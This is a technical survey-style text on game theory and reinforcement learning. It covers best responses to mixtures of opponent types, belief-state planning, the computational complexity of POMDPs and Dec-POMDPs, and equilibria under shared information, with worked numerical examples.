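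Memory also matters less when the player is nearly sure of the type. If one type has probability 1 − ε, a Markov best response to that type earns at most ε times the maximum total reward less than the best history-dependent policy. In the two-action matching game with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, always playing the likelier action earns 0.99. A player who meets mostly one kind of opponent may reasonably do without memory.

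### When memory does not help

With a single step, there is nothing to remember. The matching game at H = 1 pays 1/2 to everyone.

Memory also doesn't help if one Markov policy is a best response to every type. That policy earns Σ pₗVₗ*, which no policy can exceed. Suppose the matching game still pays 1/H when both players choose 1, but pays 1/(2H) when the player chooses 1 against 2, and nothing when the player chooses 2. Always playing 1 then earns 3/4. A player with memory learns the type after one step but can't earn more, because 1 is the best action against both types.

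The prisoner's dilemma has the same property against any mixture of Markov opponents. Their future moves don't depend on what the player does, so defecting is best in every round against every type.

Memory also doesn't help if the player's observations are uninformative. If the player in the matching game can't see the opponent's actions and receives all its rewards at the end of the episode, the weights stay at 1/2 and the player can only guess. Even if it sees everything, it must still guess at the last step if both types play 1 until then and differ only at that step. Memory is also unnecessary when the observations are informative but the state already contains the relevant information. If the state in the matching game is the opponent's last action, a Markov policy can copy that action and earn 1 − 1/(2H), as much as any policy with memory.

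Sometimes the evidence is informative but too weak to change the best action. Suppose the noisy type that favours action 1 has prior probability 0.99. Two observations of action 2 shift the odds by a factor of 81, which is less than the prior odds of 99 to 1, so the best policy in a three-step episode always plays action 1. In a four-step episode, three observations of action 2 shift the odds by a factor of 729, and the player should then switch.

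Finally, memory doesn't help if the opponent makes a separate, independent draw for every step and state. Suppose the opponent tosses H coins before play, one to choose its action at each step. This is a mixture of 2ᴴ deterministic Markov policies, or 4,096 when H = 12. After eleven steps the player has narrowed the opponent to two types but has learned nothing about the twelfth action. The mixture is equivalent to tossing a coin at each step, and the best response earns 1/2. The same reasoning applies to an opponent who picks a new type at every step without regard to the past. Zhu and Lin note that a fixed-memory best response always exists against such an opponent.

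To guarantee that some Markov policy is a best response, the draws must be independent across steps as well as across states. Suppose the matching game has two states, and the opponent tosses one coin for each state and keeps the results for the whole episode. A player who remembers what the opponent did in each state loses the first match there with probability one half and wins every later one, while a Markov policy still loses half of all matches on average.

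In Anagnostides and colleagues' work on correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws recommended actions independently for each state and shows each player its entire recommended policy before play begins. A player who has read its own recommendations still faces an ordinary Markov decision process, because the other players' actions remain independent from one state to the next. Each state in their model belongs to one step, so the players use each draw at most once.

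### When the average can replace the mixture

Zhu and Lin's equality between a mixture and its state-by-state average in repeated games is Theorem 5 in the full version of their paper. The proof begins by letting the player use "any arbitrary policy". It then writes the player's value against type l as

Vₗ = Σ πᵢ(a) · [r̄ₗ(a) + γVₗ], summing over the player's actions a,

where r̄ₗ(a) is the expected reward for action a against that type. Here πᵢ(a) is a single number for each action, the same in every round and against every type, so the player has no memory. With that restriction, the rest of the proof is correct. The value is linear in the opponent's action probabilities, and averaging the values over the types gives the value against the average.

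The equality fails for a player who copies the opponent's last action. If the matching game is repeated forever, with a reward of 1 for each match and γ = 0.9, copying earns 1/2 + γ/(1 − γ) = 9.5 against the mixture and 5 against the average. In the paper's model, each player sees all past actions and a best response may use the whole history, so the theorem as worded covers the copying player. If the theorem held for such players, learning about an unknown stationary opponent would never help in a repeated game.

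The error matters because Zhu and Lin say that if a single fixed-memory policy could replace a mixture, the best response to the mixture would also have fixed memory. Combined with Theorem 5, this would imply that every mixture of stationary policies in a repeated game has a stationary best response, but the matching game is a counterexample.

In a repeated game, the theorem's equality also holds for a player without memory when the player and the types change their behaviour with the step number. This is because the expected reward at each step is linear in the opponent's action probabilities at that step. Such a player can therefore replace the mixture with its average without losing any expected reward.

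With several states, the average can no longer replace the mixture, even for a player without memory. Zhu and Lin prove this in their next theorem by showing that the equations for the two values differ, but they give no numerical example. In the shop game, charging low and then high earns 11.6 against the average and 11.3 against the mixture. A busy week two is more likely when the rival is the low-price type, and a high price earns less against that type. Under the average, the rival's week-two price is independent of how the town came to be busy.

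Zhu and Lin attribute the failure in general games to the number of states, or to types whose memory creates extra states for the player. The matching game has one state and memoryless types, so neither explanation applies to it.

In the version published in 2026, a three-page extended abstract, Zhu and Lin replace Theorem 5 with the remark that the equivalence "happens to hold for repeated games with stationary strategies". This could mean that both sides use stationary strategies, which makes it correct, or that only the opponent does, which makes it wrong. They keep the theorem about games with several states, and none of their other theorems depends on the equivalence.

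## Belief states, and the cost of computing the response

A best response to a mixture may depend on the whole history, but the player only needs to store the step, the current state and the weights on the types. These determine how likely each opponent action is. Together with the action the opponent then takes, they also determine the new weights. An action that is best after one history is therefore best after any other history that leads to the same step, state and weights.

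The weights on the opponent's types are the player's belief state. They add up to 1, so L types need only L − 1 numbers. In the matching game with noisy types, who play their favoured action with probability 0.9, the opponent can produce 2,048 different sequences in the first eleven steps, but the weights depend only on the number of 1s minus the number of 2s, which takes only 12 values. If the types never randomise, each observation can rule out types but leaves the relative odds of the rest unchanged, so L types give at most 2ᴸ − 1 beliefs, however long the episode. If the types have m-memory, the player also needs the record of the last m steps.

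### Planning with beliefs

Write V(h, s, w) for the most the player can still earn from step h onwards, in state s with weights w. After step H it is zero, and before that

V(h, s, w) = maxₐ Σ wₗ · ρₗ(b | h, s) · [ r(h, s, (a, b)) + Σ P(s′ | h, s, (a, b)) · V(h + 1, s′, w′) ],

where the first sum runs over types l and opponent actions b, the second over next states s′, and w′ₗ is wₗρₗ(b | h, s) divided by its sum over the types. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System*, give the discounted version. The equation is the same backward planning that the shop owner used against a known rival, except that the new weights w′ appear inside the sum. An action can therefore be worth taking because it leads to situations in which the types behave differently.

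This makes the player's problem a POMDP. The hidden part of the state is the opponent's type, which stays the same for the whole episode, and the opponent's actions give partial information about it.

The value V is convex in the weights. A complete plan for the rest of the episode specifies the player's reaction to everything it might see. Because these reactions don't depend on the player's beliefs, the amount vₗ that the plan earns against type l doesn't depend on the weights. The plan's expected reward is therefore Σ wₗvₗ, which is linear in the weights. V is the maximum of these linear functions over all plans, so it is convex.

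Because the value function is convex in the belief, free information never lowers the player's expected value. A signal moves the belief to one of several new beliefs whose probability-weighted average is the old belief, so the average value at the new beliefs, with the same weights, is at least the value at the old one. But a player often has to give up reward to get the signal.

### Paying for information

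Suppose the opponent in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is an unconditional cooperator with probability 0.2 and a tit-for-tat player with probability 0.8. The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 as before, and the discount factor is 0.9. As long as the player cooperates, both types cooperate too, and the player learns nothing about which type it faces. To find out, it has to defect and see what the opponent does in the next round.

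| Plan | Against always-cooperate | Against tit-for-tat | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 50 | 14 | 21.2 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Defect twice, then act on what was seen | 50 | 27.77 | 32.22 |
| Defect, cooperate, then act on what was seen | 48.2 | 29.3 | **33.08** |
| Know the type from the start | 50 | 30 | 34 |

The best plan is to defect in round one and cooperate in round two. From round three on, the player always defects if the opponent cooperated in round two, and always cooperates otherwise. Against tit-for-tat, this plan gains 2 in round one and loses 3 in round two, a net loss of 0.7 after discounting. Against an opponent who always cooperates, it gains 18.2.

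Let q be the probability that the opponent always cooperates. The value of the game is the largest of 30, 29.3 + 18.9q and 27.77 + 22.23q, so it is convex and piecewise linear in q. Always cooperating is best if q is below 1/27, the single probe is best if q is between 1/27 and 17/37, and the double defection is best if q is above 17/37. A patient player therefore does better by probing even if only one opponent in 26 always cooperates.

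The best Markov policy here is to always cooperate, which earns 30. The best response needs only the round number and one step of memory. From round four on, the player can repeat its own last move, because that move already reflects what it learned in round two.

An easier way to plan is to treat the current weights as fixed, solve the resulting Markov decision process, act, update the weights and solve again. Zhu and Lin point out that this ignores the effect of future observations on the belief, so it can be suboptimal. In the example, a player using this method never defects to test the opponent. With fixed weights, the opponent appears to forgive each defection 20% of the time, so defecting once and then cooperating is worth 29.84, less than the 30 from always cooperating. The player cooperates and sees the opponent cooperate, which gives it no evidence about the opponent's strategy.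 Its weights stay the same, and it makes the same choice in every round.

Approximations like this are still necessary in large games. Zhu and Lin tested 13 planners on a route-planning problem that ranges from about 70 states with two agents to about 4.6 × 10¹⁴⁵ states with 50. Exact planning over beliefs is feasible only for tiny instances. A simple class of cautious planners, called safe agents, did well enough in most cases.

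### From mixtures to hidden states and back

In their paper on constant-memory strategies, Zhu and Lin write out the POMDP for a mixture of m-memory policies. Its state consists of the record of the last m steps, the game's state and the opponents' types. The player observes everything except the types, which never change. The record and the game's state change as they do in the game. The proof shows that the player has the same information in the POMDP as in the game and that every course of play has the same probability in both, so every policy earns the same.

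The first of these checks needs a record of at least one step. If the types are stationary and the record is empty, the player in the POMDP sees only the game's state. In the matching game, it would then never see the opponent's actions and could do no better than guess. Treating stationary types as 1-memory policies fixes the construction.

The reverse direction matters for the cost of computation, because it shows that mixtures can be as difficult as other hidden-state problems. A latent MDP is a decision problem whose dynamics come from a finite list, with one entry drawn at the start of each episode and not revealed. Liu and colleagues turn any latent MDP with rewards of 0 or 1 into a Markov game against a mixture of Markov policies. Each step of the latent MDP becomes two steps of the game:

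1. The learner chooses action a in state s, and the game moves to a new state labelled (s, a). The opponent's action has no effect, and there is no reward.
2. The opponent chooses a pair (s′, r′). The game moves to s′ and the learner receives r′. The learner's action has no effect.

The opponent draws one entry l of the list before play and keeps it. In state (s, a), it chooses s′ with the probability that entry l gives to s′, and sets r′ to the reward in entry l. For each fixed l, this is a Markov policy, because it depends only on the current state (s, a). Seeing the opponent's action gives the learner no extra information, since the learner would have seen the next state and the reward anyway.

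A decision problem with S states, A actions and H steps becomes a game with SA + S states and 2H steps, in which the opponent has 2S actions. For example, suppose a shop owner has no rival but doesn't know which of two kinds of town the shop is in. With two states, two prices and twelve weeks, the owner's problem becomes a game with six states and 24 steps, in which the opponent has four actions.

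Zhu and Lin give a shorter construction for the same purpose, without the extra step, but the resulting game can be easier than the latent MDP it is meant to represent. When the list has no more entries than there are states, each type can play an action that identifies its entry. The player sees the opponent's actions in Zhu and Lin's model, so it knows the entry after one step. Liu and colleagues' construction avoids this problem.

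They also simulate an arbitrary POMDP, using a single opponent with unlimited memory. The players again take turns. After the learner acts, the opponent uses the full history to compute each observation's probability in the POMDP, samples one, and the game moves to a state labelled with that observation. The opponent's policy is fixed, and the learner may even know it. A single opponent who remembers the full history can therefore leave the learner with any POMDP, whereas a single Markov opponent leaves it with an ordinary MDP. Liu and colleagues use both simulations to prove lower bounds on regret.

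### How hard the computation is

Theorists call a problem easy if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem's description. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and most theorists think PSPACE-hard problems are harder still.

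Backward planning finds the best response to one known Markov opponent in polynomial time. Planning in a POMDP is PSPACE-hard even when the player knows the model exactly, and Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) report in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* that getting within a constant of the best value is also PSPACE-hard. They explain that an optimal policy probably has no short description in general, which would make it hard to write down as well as to find. Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) report in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* that planning in a known latent MDP is PSPACE-hard too. Liu and colleagues' construction implies the same for computing the best response to a known mixture of Markov policies.

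These results allow the number of types to grow with the problem. With two types, the belief is a single number, so the player can plan on a grid of beliefs. A grid with spacing 0.01 has 101 points for two types but about 4.3 trillion for ten.

Over an infinite horizon with discounting, no algorithm can always decide whether some policy in a POMDP earns at least a given amount. Zhu and Lin conjecture that mixtures of a few constant-memory policies are enough to make the question undecidable. Undecidability applies only to exact answers. In the prisoner's dilemma example, the payoffs after round 100 are worth less than 0.002 in total, so a player can ignore them and solve a finite problem, though perhaps very slowly.

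Earlier work on repeated games studied opponents that are finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states that read the other players' moves and choose the next action. Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, showed that computing a best response to known automata takes polynomial time if the number of players is fixed, and is difficult otherwise. The player has to track the combined internal states of all the automata, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of opponents. Ten opponents with four internal states each have about a million combinations.

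Ben-Porath (1990), in *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games*, studied a single opponent that draws its automaton at random. Finding a best response, or checking whether a given automaton is one, is then difficult in general, but both problems become polynomial if the number of possible automata is fixed in advance. If the automata are deterministic, this is because, after any history, each one is either ruled out or in a known internal state, so L automata with k states each give at most (k + 1)ᴸ situations. This bound is polynomial in k for fixed L but exponential in L.

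A best response can also be simpler than the method for finding it. Nachbar and Zame, in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, note that every automaton has a best response that is itself an automaton, but that an automaton may not be able to find it. A general-purpose computer always can. If the opponent can be any computer program, however, some opponents have no best response that a program can play.

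### The best Markov response to a mixture

Finding the best Markov policy is also NP-hard. Liu and colleagues prove this by adapting a construction of Steimle and colleagues that encodes 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₅", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true.

In the game, the learner sets the variables to true or false one at a time. The opponent draws a clause at random before play and then, at every step, plays the action that names it. As soon as a choice makes the clause true, the game moves to a winning state that gives a reward of 1 at the end. If the variables run out first, the reward is 0. A deterministic Markov policy assigns a value to every variable, and its expected reward is the share of clauses that the assignment makes true. Some Markov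 policy therefore has an expected reward of 1 exactly when the formula has a solution.

If every clause contains three different variables, a player with memory can win this game every time. The opponent's first action reveals the clause while at least two of its variables are still to come, so the player can use one of them to make the clause true. For example, any choice of values for three variables makes exactly seven of the eight possible clauses true. The best Markov policy therefore earns 7/8, while the best history-dependent policy earns 1 and is also easier to find. If the player can't see the opponent's actions, it learns only that it hasn't won yet, so memory doesn't help and the best response of any kind is as hard to find as the best Markov one.

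Setting each variable by a coin toss makes a clause with three different variables true with probability 7/8, so each of these games has a Markov policy that earns at least 7/8. The hardness concerns the reward above that level.

### When a memoryless policy should randomise

Liu and colleagues note that the best Markov policy can always be deterministic. An episode reaches each step only once, so the policy uses its action probabilities for a given step and state at most once per episode. If all its other choices stay fixed, its expected reward is linear in those probabilities, so moving all the probability to the best action does not lower the reward. Doing this for every step and state in turn gives a deterministic policy that is at least as good.

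The argument fails for stationary policies, which use the same probabilities every time a state comes up. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan give an example in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* with two hidden states that look the same to the player. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and moves to the other state, while the other action gives −R and leaves the state unchanged. The action that gives R in one state gives −R in the other.

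With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, a player who always takes the same action earns at best 1 in the first round and −1 in every later round, a discounted total of at most −8. Flipping a fair coin each round to choose the action earns 0 on average. Alternating between the two actions loses at most the first round and wins all the others, so it earns at least 8. A player who could see the states would earn 10.

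Randomising helps a stationary player because it cannot choose when to change its action. It helped less against tit-for-tat, where cooperating with a fixed probability slightly beat both constant plans at a discount factor of 0.6. In both examples, a player who can count the rounds does better without randomising.

### When a short window is nearly enough

A player can also avoid computing beliefs by treating the last m steps as the state and solving the resulting MDP. This works well if old observations have little effect on the current belief. The technical condition is filter stability, meaning that two observers who start with different beliefs and then see the same events end up with nearly the same belief. *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (2026) cites two kinds of sufficient condition, one on how informative the observations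 are and the other on how quickly the hidden state changes.

Golowich and colleagues take the first approach, which they call observability. A POMDP is c-observable if any two beliefs about the hidden state lead to predictions about the next observation that differ by at least c times as much as the beliefs do. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has c = 1/2. The two noisy types in the matching game have c = 0.8.

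Suppose one observer starts with the correct belief and another starts by treating all hidden states as equally likely. After t steps, the expected distance between their beliefs is provably at most (1 − c⁴)ᵗ times the number of hidden states. For the noisy types, this bound is 0.14 after five steps. For the half-reliable sensor with ten hidden states, the bound takes 108 steps to fall below 0.01. This bound allows near-optimal planning in quasipolynomial time, which is slightly more than polynomial. The method places no conditions on how the hidden state changes, so an opponent's type can stay fixed. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) uses the same contraction of beliefs to learn an unknown POMDP.

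Observability is a demanding condition for mixtures. If three types choose between two prices, some pairs of different beliefs predict the same price with the same probability, so c is zero. It is also zero if the types act alike at some steps. Suppose the opponent reveals its type in step one, plays the same action whatever its type until the last step, and then acts on its type again. Just before the last step, a short window of the opponent's moves gives no information about its type. The player could carry the information forward in its own moves, as in the probing example, but only if those moves are free to use this way.

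For types that never change, Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues assume instead that, in every state and after every action, any two types give next-state distributions that differ by at least δ in total variation, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. The player can then identify the type among L possibilities with error probability ε after about log(L/ε)/δ² steps. With two types, δ = 0.8 and ε = 0.01, this is about eight steps, up to a constant factor. A player can keep the full history for that long, then choose the most likely type and play a Markov best response to it. The memory has to cover the beginning of the episode rather than the most recent steps.

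The second approach requires the hidden state to keep changing. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) claims that filter stability holds if every state can move to several others, or if every observation can come from several states. The second condition is not enough by itself. If the type never changes and both types always act alike, every observation can come from either type, but the observers' beliefs never get closer to each other.

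Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, assume that every hidden state moves to every other with probability at least α, whatever the player does, and that every state produces every observation with probability at least β. With S hidden states and rewards between −1 and 1, a player who uses only the last m steps then loses at most 4(1 − Sαβ)ᵐ⁻¹/(1 − γ)² in value. Since α must be positive, the result doesn't apply to an opponent who draws a type and keeps it. It can apply to an opponent who switches between types, as in *Anticipating Oblivious Opponents in Stochastic Games* (2024), where the opponent moves among a known list of policies according to a Markov chain. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) extends finite windows to several players with private observations.

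When an opponent's type changes over time, a best response can need only a short memory. Suppose the noisy opponent in the matching game changes type with probability 0.1 after each step. If the player starts with even odds, the probability they assign to either type never rises above 0.89, so a single observation is always enough to reverse their guess. The best response is to copy the opponent's last action, which matches 75.6% of the time. If the opponent never changes type, the player must count all past actions.

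Jordan and Kamgarpour's bound is loose in the example, where a window of m = 1 is already optimal. With α = β = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 400 × 0.98ᵐ⁻¹, which stays above 10, the most the player could earn in total, until m reaches 184. Each extra step in the window also multiplies the amount of play their method needs to learn the model by about 400. The theorem establishes that the loss shrinks exponentially as the window grows, but it doesn't determine how long a window a player should use.

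## Games in which players do not see the state

A player who sees the state and knows that its opponents follow Markov policies doesn't need memory to best respond, but a player who can't see the state may need it even against one known partner whose policy is memoryless.

Suppose a hidden state is 1 or 2 with equal chance and stays the same for the whole episode. At every step, the partner gets a fresh signal that matches the state with probability 0.8, and plays the action that matches the signal. The other player sees the partner's actions but neither the signals nor the state. It earns 1 at each step in which its own action matches the state, and learns its total only at the end.

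The partner's latest action matches the state 80% of the time. The majority of the latest three actions matches it 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2), and the majority of the latest five matches it 94.2% of the time. Over 12 steps, a player expects to earn 6 by ignoring the partner, 9.3 by copying the latest action, and 10.66 by following the majority of all the partner's actions so far.

The partner's past actions help the player because they all depend on the same hidden state. Each one shifts the odds on the state by a factor of 4, so the player only has to remember how many more 1s than 2s the partner has played, as it did against the noisy types in the matching game. If the player could see the state, the partner's actions would give it no further information, and a Markov policy would earn the full 12.

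### The model

A partially observable Markov game is a Markov game in which each player gets a private observation instead of seeing the state. At each step h, in state s, the environment draws a joint observation o = (o₁, …, oₙ) from a distribution O(· | h, s) and shows player i only oᵢ. The players then act simultaneously, and the rewards and next state depend on the state and joint action as before. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) defines the game this way and lets a policy use whatever its player has seen, including anything the players tell one another. A memoryless policy here uses the step number and the latest observation, because the players cannot see the state.

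If all players have the same reward, the game is a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. It models a team whose members can't freely pool what they see, such as two robots that can't communicate while pushing a box together. The example is from *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013). With one player, a Dec-POMDP is an ordinary POMDP.

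### The partner's memory is part of what is hidden

Suppose the players other than i follow known policies, which may depend on their own whole histories. Player i then faces a POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (s, τ₋ᵢ), where s is the state of the game and τ₋ᵢ is the other players' histories. This pair determines the probabilities of the others' joint actions. Together with player i's action, it therefore determines the probabilities of the reward, the next state and the new histories. The state s alone is not enough, because the others' actions can also depend on their histories.

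After playing aᵢ and observing o′ᵢ, the player updates its belief b by

b′(s′, (τ₋ᵢ, a₋ᵢ, o′₋ᵢ)) ∝ Σ b(s, τ₋ᵢ) · π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | τ₋ᵢ) · P(s′ | h, s, a) · O(o′ | h + 1, s′), summing over s.

If the player also sees the others' actions, it keeps only the terms that contain those actions. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) sets up this problem without restricting the others' policies.

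A change to the signal example shows why the histories matter. Suppose the partner now plays the majority of its signals so far, and keeps its previous action when they are tied. The player earns 1 for matching the partner and knows that the state is 1. If the partner opened with 1, its third action will be 1 with probability 0.96, because it will play 2 only if its next two signals are both wrong. If it opened with 2, that probability is 0.64. The partner's past actions therefore help the player predict the next one even though the player knows the state, because the partner's choice depends on the signals it remembers.

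The number of possible histories grows quickly, so a partner who has received 12 binary signals could have seen any of 4,096 sequences. *Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (Nair, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) nevertheless used best responses to search for good team policies. Its method, JESP, fixes every player's policy but one, computes that player's best response, moves on to the next player, and stops when nobody can improve. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) still builds on this method.

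Over an infinite horizon, histories grow without bound. *Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) therefore gives each player a controller, a finite automaton that reads the player's observations and has K internal states, called nodes. A player then needs beliefs only about the state and the others' current nodes. For instance, the partner who plays the majority needs to remember only its last action and the running difference between its signals, not their order.

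With A actions and O observations, a player has at most Aᴷ · Kᴷᴼ deterministic controllers with K memory states. For two actions and two observations, that is 64 for K = 2, 5,832 for K = 3 and about a million for K = 4. Because this number is finite and the search accepts only changes that raise the team's reward, the search must stop. With an exact solver, it stops at a Nash equilibrium, but that equilibrium can be poor. Suppose the team earns 2 when both players choose action 1, 1 when both choose action 2, and 0 otherwise. Two players who start with action 2 stay there, because neither gains by switching alone. The usual remedy is to restart from random controllers.

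*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) limits each player to a bounded internal state, so the storage its algorithm needs grows linearly with the horizon instead of exponentially.

### Beliefs about beliefs

These methods treat one player's problem at a time, assuming the other players' policies are known. If the others are also working out what to do, their actions depend on what they believe about that player, who has to take this into account.

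Suppose that in step one only the player gets a signal, and the player follows it by playing 1. In step two the partner, who saw this action, gets a signal. If the signal is 1, the partner plays 1. If it is 2, the evidence is balanced, and we assume the partner copies the player's action. The partner plays 1 either way, so its action carries no information, and the player should still believe with probability 0.8 that the state is 1. A player who mistook the partner's action for an independent signal would raise this to 0.94. To avoid the mistake, the player needs to know what the partner believed about the player's signal.

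The partner may reason about the player in the same way, so their beliefs about each other can nest without end. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) limits the nesting to a chosen finite depth, because infinitely nested beliefs correspond to policies that no program can compute. A level-0 model of another player contains no beliefs about anyone's beliefs. A level-1 player has beliefs about the physical state and about the other's level-0 model, a level-2 player has beliefs about level-1 models, and so on. Each level is a set of POMDPs whose solutions are used to solve the level above.

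An equilibrium avoids the regress in another way. It specifies a policy for every player, and each player assumes that the others follow theirs, so each player again has a POMDP to solve.

### One player's best response and the team's best plan

Computing a best response to players who follow known controllers of modest size is no harder than solving a POMDP, which is PSPACE-complete when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. Choosing all the policies together is harder. Bernstein and colleagues prove that, for two or more players, deciding whether a team can earn a given total is complete for NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Such a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP. Exact algorithms probably need doubly exponential time in the worst case, whereas exponential time suffices for POMDPs. With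 three or more players, the problem is NEXP-complete even if their pooled observations always reveal the state.

The proof encodes a tiling puzzle. Given some types of square tile, rules for which types may sit next to each other, and the size n of a square grid, the puzzle is to decide whether the tiles can fill the grid. In the game, the environment draws two grid positions at random and reveals one to each player, one binary digit at a time. Each player then names a tile for its own position. The team earns 0 if the two answers could belong to one correct tiling and −1 otherwise, for example if the positions are the same and the tiles differ. The state records how the two positions are related but not the positions themselves, which are stored only in the players' memories. The team can achieve an expected reward of 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

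On a 1,024 by 1,024 grid, revealing the positions takes 40 steps, and each player has to remember 20 digits. Each player's policy is a table of about a million tiles, one per position. Once one player's table is fixed, the other can choose its tile for each position separately, since that tile matters only when the position comes up. If neither table is fixed, each entry constrains entries in the other table, which constrain further entries, so the tiles have to fit together across the whole grid.

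Some teams need no memory. Suppose each of several delivery robots sees only its own position, which depends only on its own moves, and the team's reward depends on all their positions. A robot learns nothing about the others' positions from its own history, so at each step it can average over them, which leaves an ordinary Markov decision process over its own position. It therefore has a best response that uses only the step and its own position, and replacing the robots' policies with such responses one at a time never lowers the team's reward. *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (2012) proves that optimal policies in such problems depend only on each player's local state. These policies are short enough to write down, and *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the decision problem falls from NEXP-complete to NP-complete.

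### Planning with what everyone knows

A planner that chooses policies for the whole team can work through the game step by step without seeing any of the players' observations. According to *Multi-agent active perception with prediction rewards* (2020), it can summarise the policies chosen so far by the probability distribution they produce over states and joint observation histories. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the players share some of what they see, the planner can do better.

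Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, imagine a coordinator who sees only the information all the players share. Because it lacks their private information, the coordinator gives each player a prescription, a rule that turns private information into an action, instead of choosing the actions itself. In a one-step game where two players each see one shared bit and one private bit and choose between two actions, each player has 16 policies, so the team has 256 pairs to compare. The coordinator compares 16 pairs of prescriptions for each value of the shared bit, or 32 in total.

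Over several steps, the coordinator's problem is a POMDP. The hidden state consists of the game's state and all the players' private information, the observations are whatever the players newly share, and the actions are the prescriptions. The coordinator can therefore plan using its belief about the hidden state given the common information, so each player needs only this belief and its own private information to choose an action.

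Suppose both players in the signal game get a fresh signal at every step and reveal it to each other one step later, and the team earns 1 when both name the state. By step three they share four past signals, and each holds one new one. These five signals have 32 possible combinations, so each player has about 4.3 billion possible rules based only on signals for this step alone. The coordinator's belief depends only on how many more of the four shared signals were 1 than 2. This difference has five possible values, and the coordinator compares 16 pairs of prescriptions for each. In the best plan, each player follows its own signal if the shared signals are tied and the shared majority otherwise.

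This reduction in memory comes from choosing the policies together, and Nayyar and colleagues stress that it doesn't follow from studying one player's best response. If the partner's policy is to repeat the first signal they shared, and the player earns 1 for matching it, the player has to remember that signal, although it is no better evidence about the state than the other three. A best response to an arbitrary partner may need the entire common history, while a team whose members all use the coordinator's belief can do equally well without it. The survey *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) notes that earlier work had used versions of the idea for particular arrangements, such as periodic sharing.

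### Equilibria when players share information

Players with different interests can't simply hand their planning to a coordinator, and their beliefs may depend on how the others have been playing. Suppose the partner in the original signal game has played 1 three times. If it acts on a fresh signal each time, the odds that the state is 1 are 64 to 1. If it keeps repeating its first signal, they are 4 to 1. So a player can't plan for the later steps without first settling what everyone does in the earlier ones. Backward planning is therefore much easier in games where everyone sees the state, and Anagnostides and colleagues say that their algorithm for correlated equilibria depends on it.

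Liu and Zhang restore backward planning by assuming that beliefs given the common information don't depend on past policies. The assumption holds if the players share the signals themselves, because a signal means the same whatever policy its receiver follows. The paper lists five arrangements that satisfy it, including one in which the players share everything with a one-step delay and another in which nobody's actions affect the state and the players share observations with a longer fixed delay.

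They also assume observability, with the same constant c as in a single-player POMDP. The condition applies to the players' joint observation, so one player may see very little. If only one player gets a signal, and it is right 80% of the time, c = 0.6.

Liu and Zhang prove that with only sharing or only observability, computing even an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard, both when the players' interests coincide and when they are opposed. A team that shares everything is in effect a single player in a POMDP, which is already hard to solve without observability. With observability but no sharing, one player might see the state but be unable to affect anything, while the other makes all the decisions and gets only uninformative observations. Their joint observation reveals the state, but the player who acts still faces a POMDP without observability.

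With both assumptions, planning over the full common information is still too slow. If players remember everything they have seen and done, the number of combinations of common and private information at step h is at least (OA)ʰ⁻¹, where O and A now count joint observations and joint actions. With four of each, that is about 17.6 trillion at step 12. Liu and Zhang therefore keep only a recent window of the common information, which observability justifies for the same reason as in a single-player POMDP. For all five arrangements, they find an approximate Nash equilibrium when the players' interests coincide or are opposed, and an approximate correlated equilibrium otherwise, in quasipolynomial time. If the players have to learn the game by playing it, the time and the amount of play are both

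(AO)^(C · c⁻⁴ · log(SHO/(cε))) · log(1/δ),

where ε is the allowed error, δ the chance of failure and C a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. Halving c multiplies the exponent by more than 16, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the signals get noisier.

An equilibrium for a team may still be worse than its best plan. To find the best plan, the algorithm must choose all the prescriptions at a step jointly, which is NP-hard even for two players. It becomes tractable if, for example, only one player at a time can affect the state, or if the players form a hierarchy in which each knows everything those below it know. Four of the five arrangements meet one of these conditions. Under one-step delayed sharing, the game also has to split into parts, one for each player, that don't affect each other.

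### When an adversary chooses the observations

In all these games, fixed probabilities determine what a player observes. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, study a game in which an adversary chooses what the agent observes. The adversary sees the true state and picks a report from a list allowed for that state. The agent sees only the report, acts on it, and earns a reward that the adversary tries to keep low. Most earlier work restricted both sides to memoryless policies.

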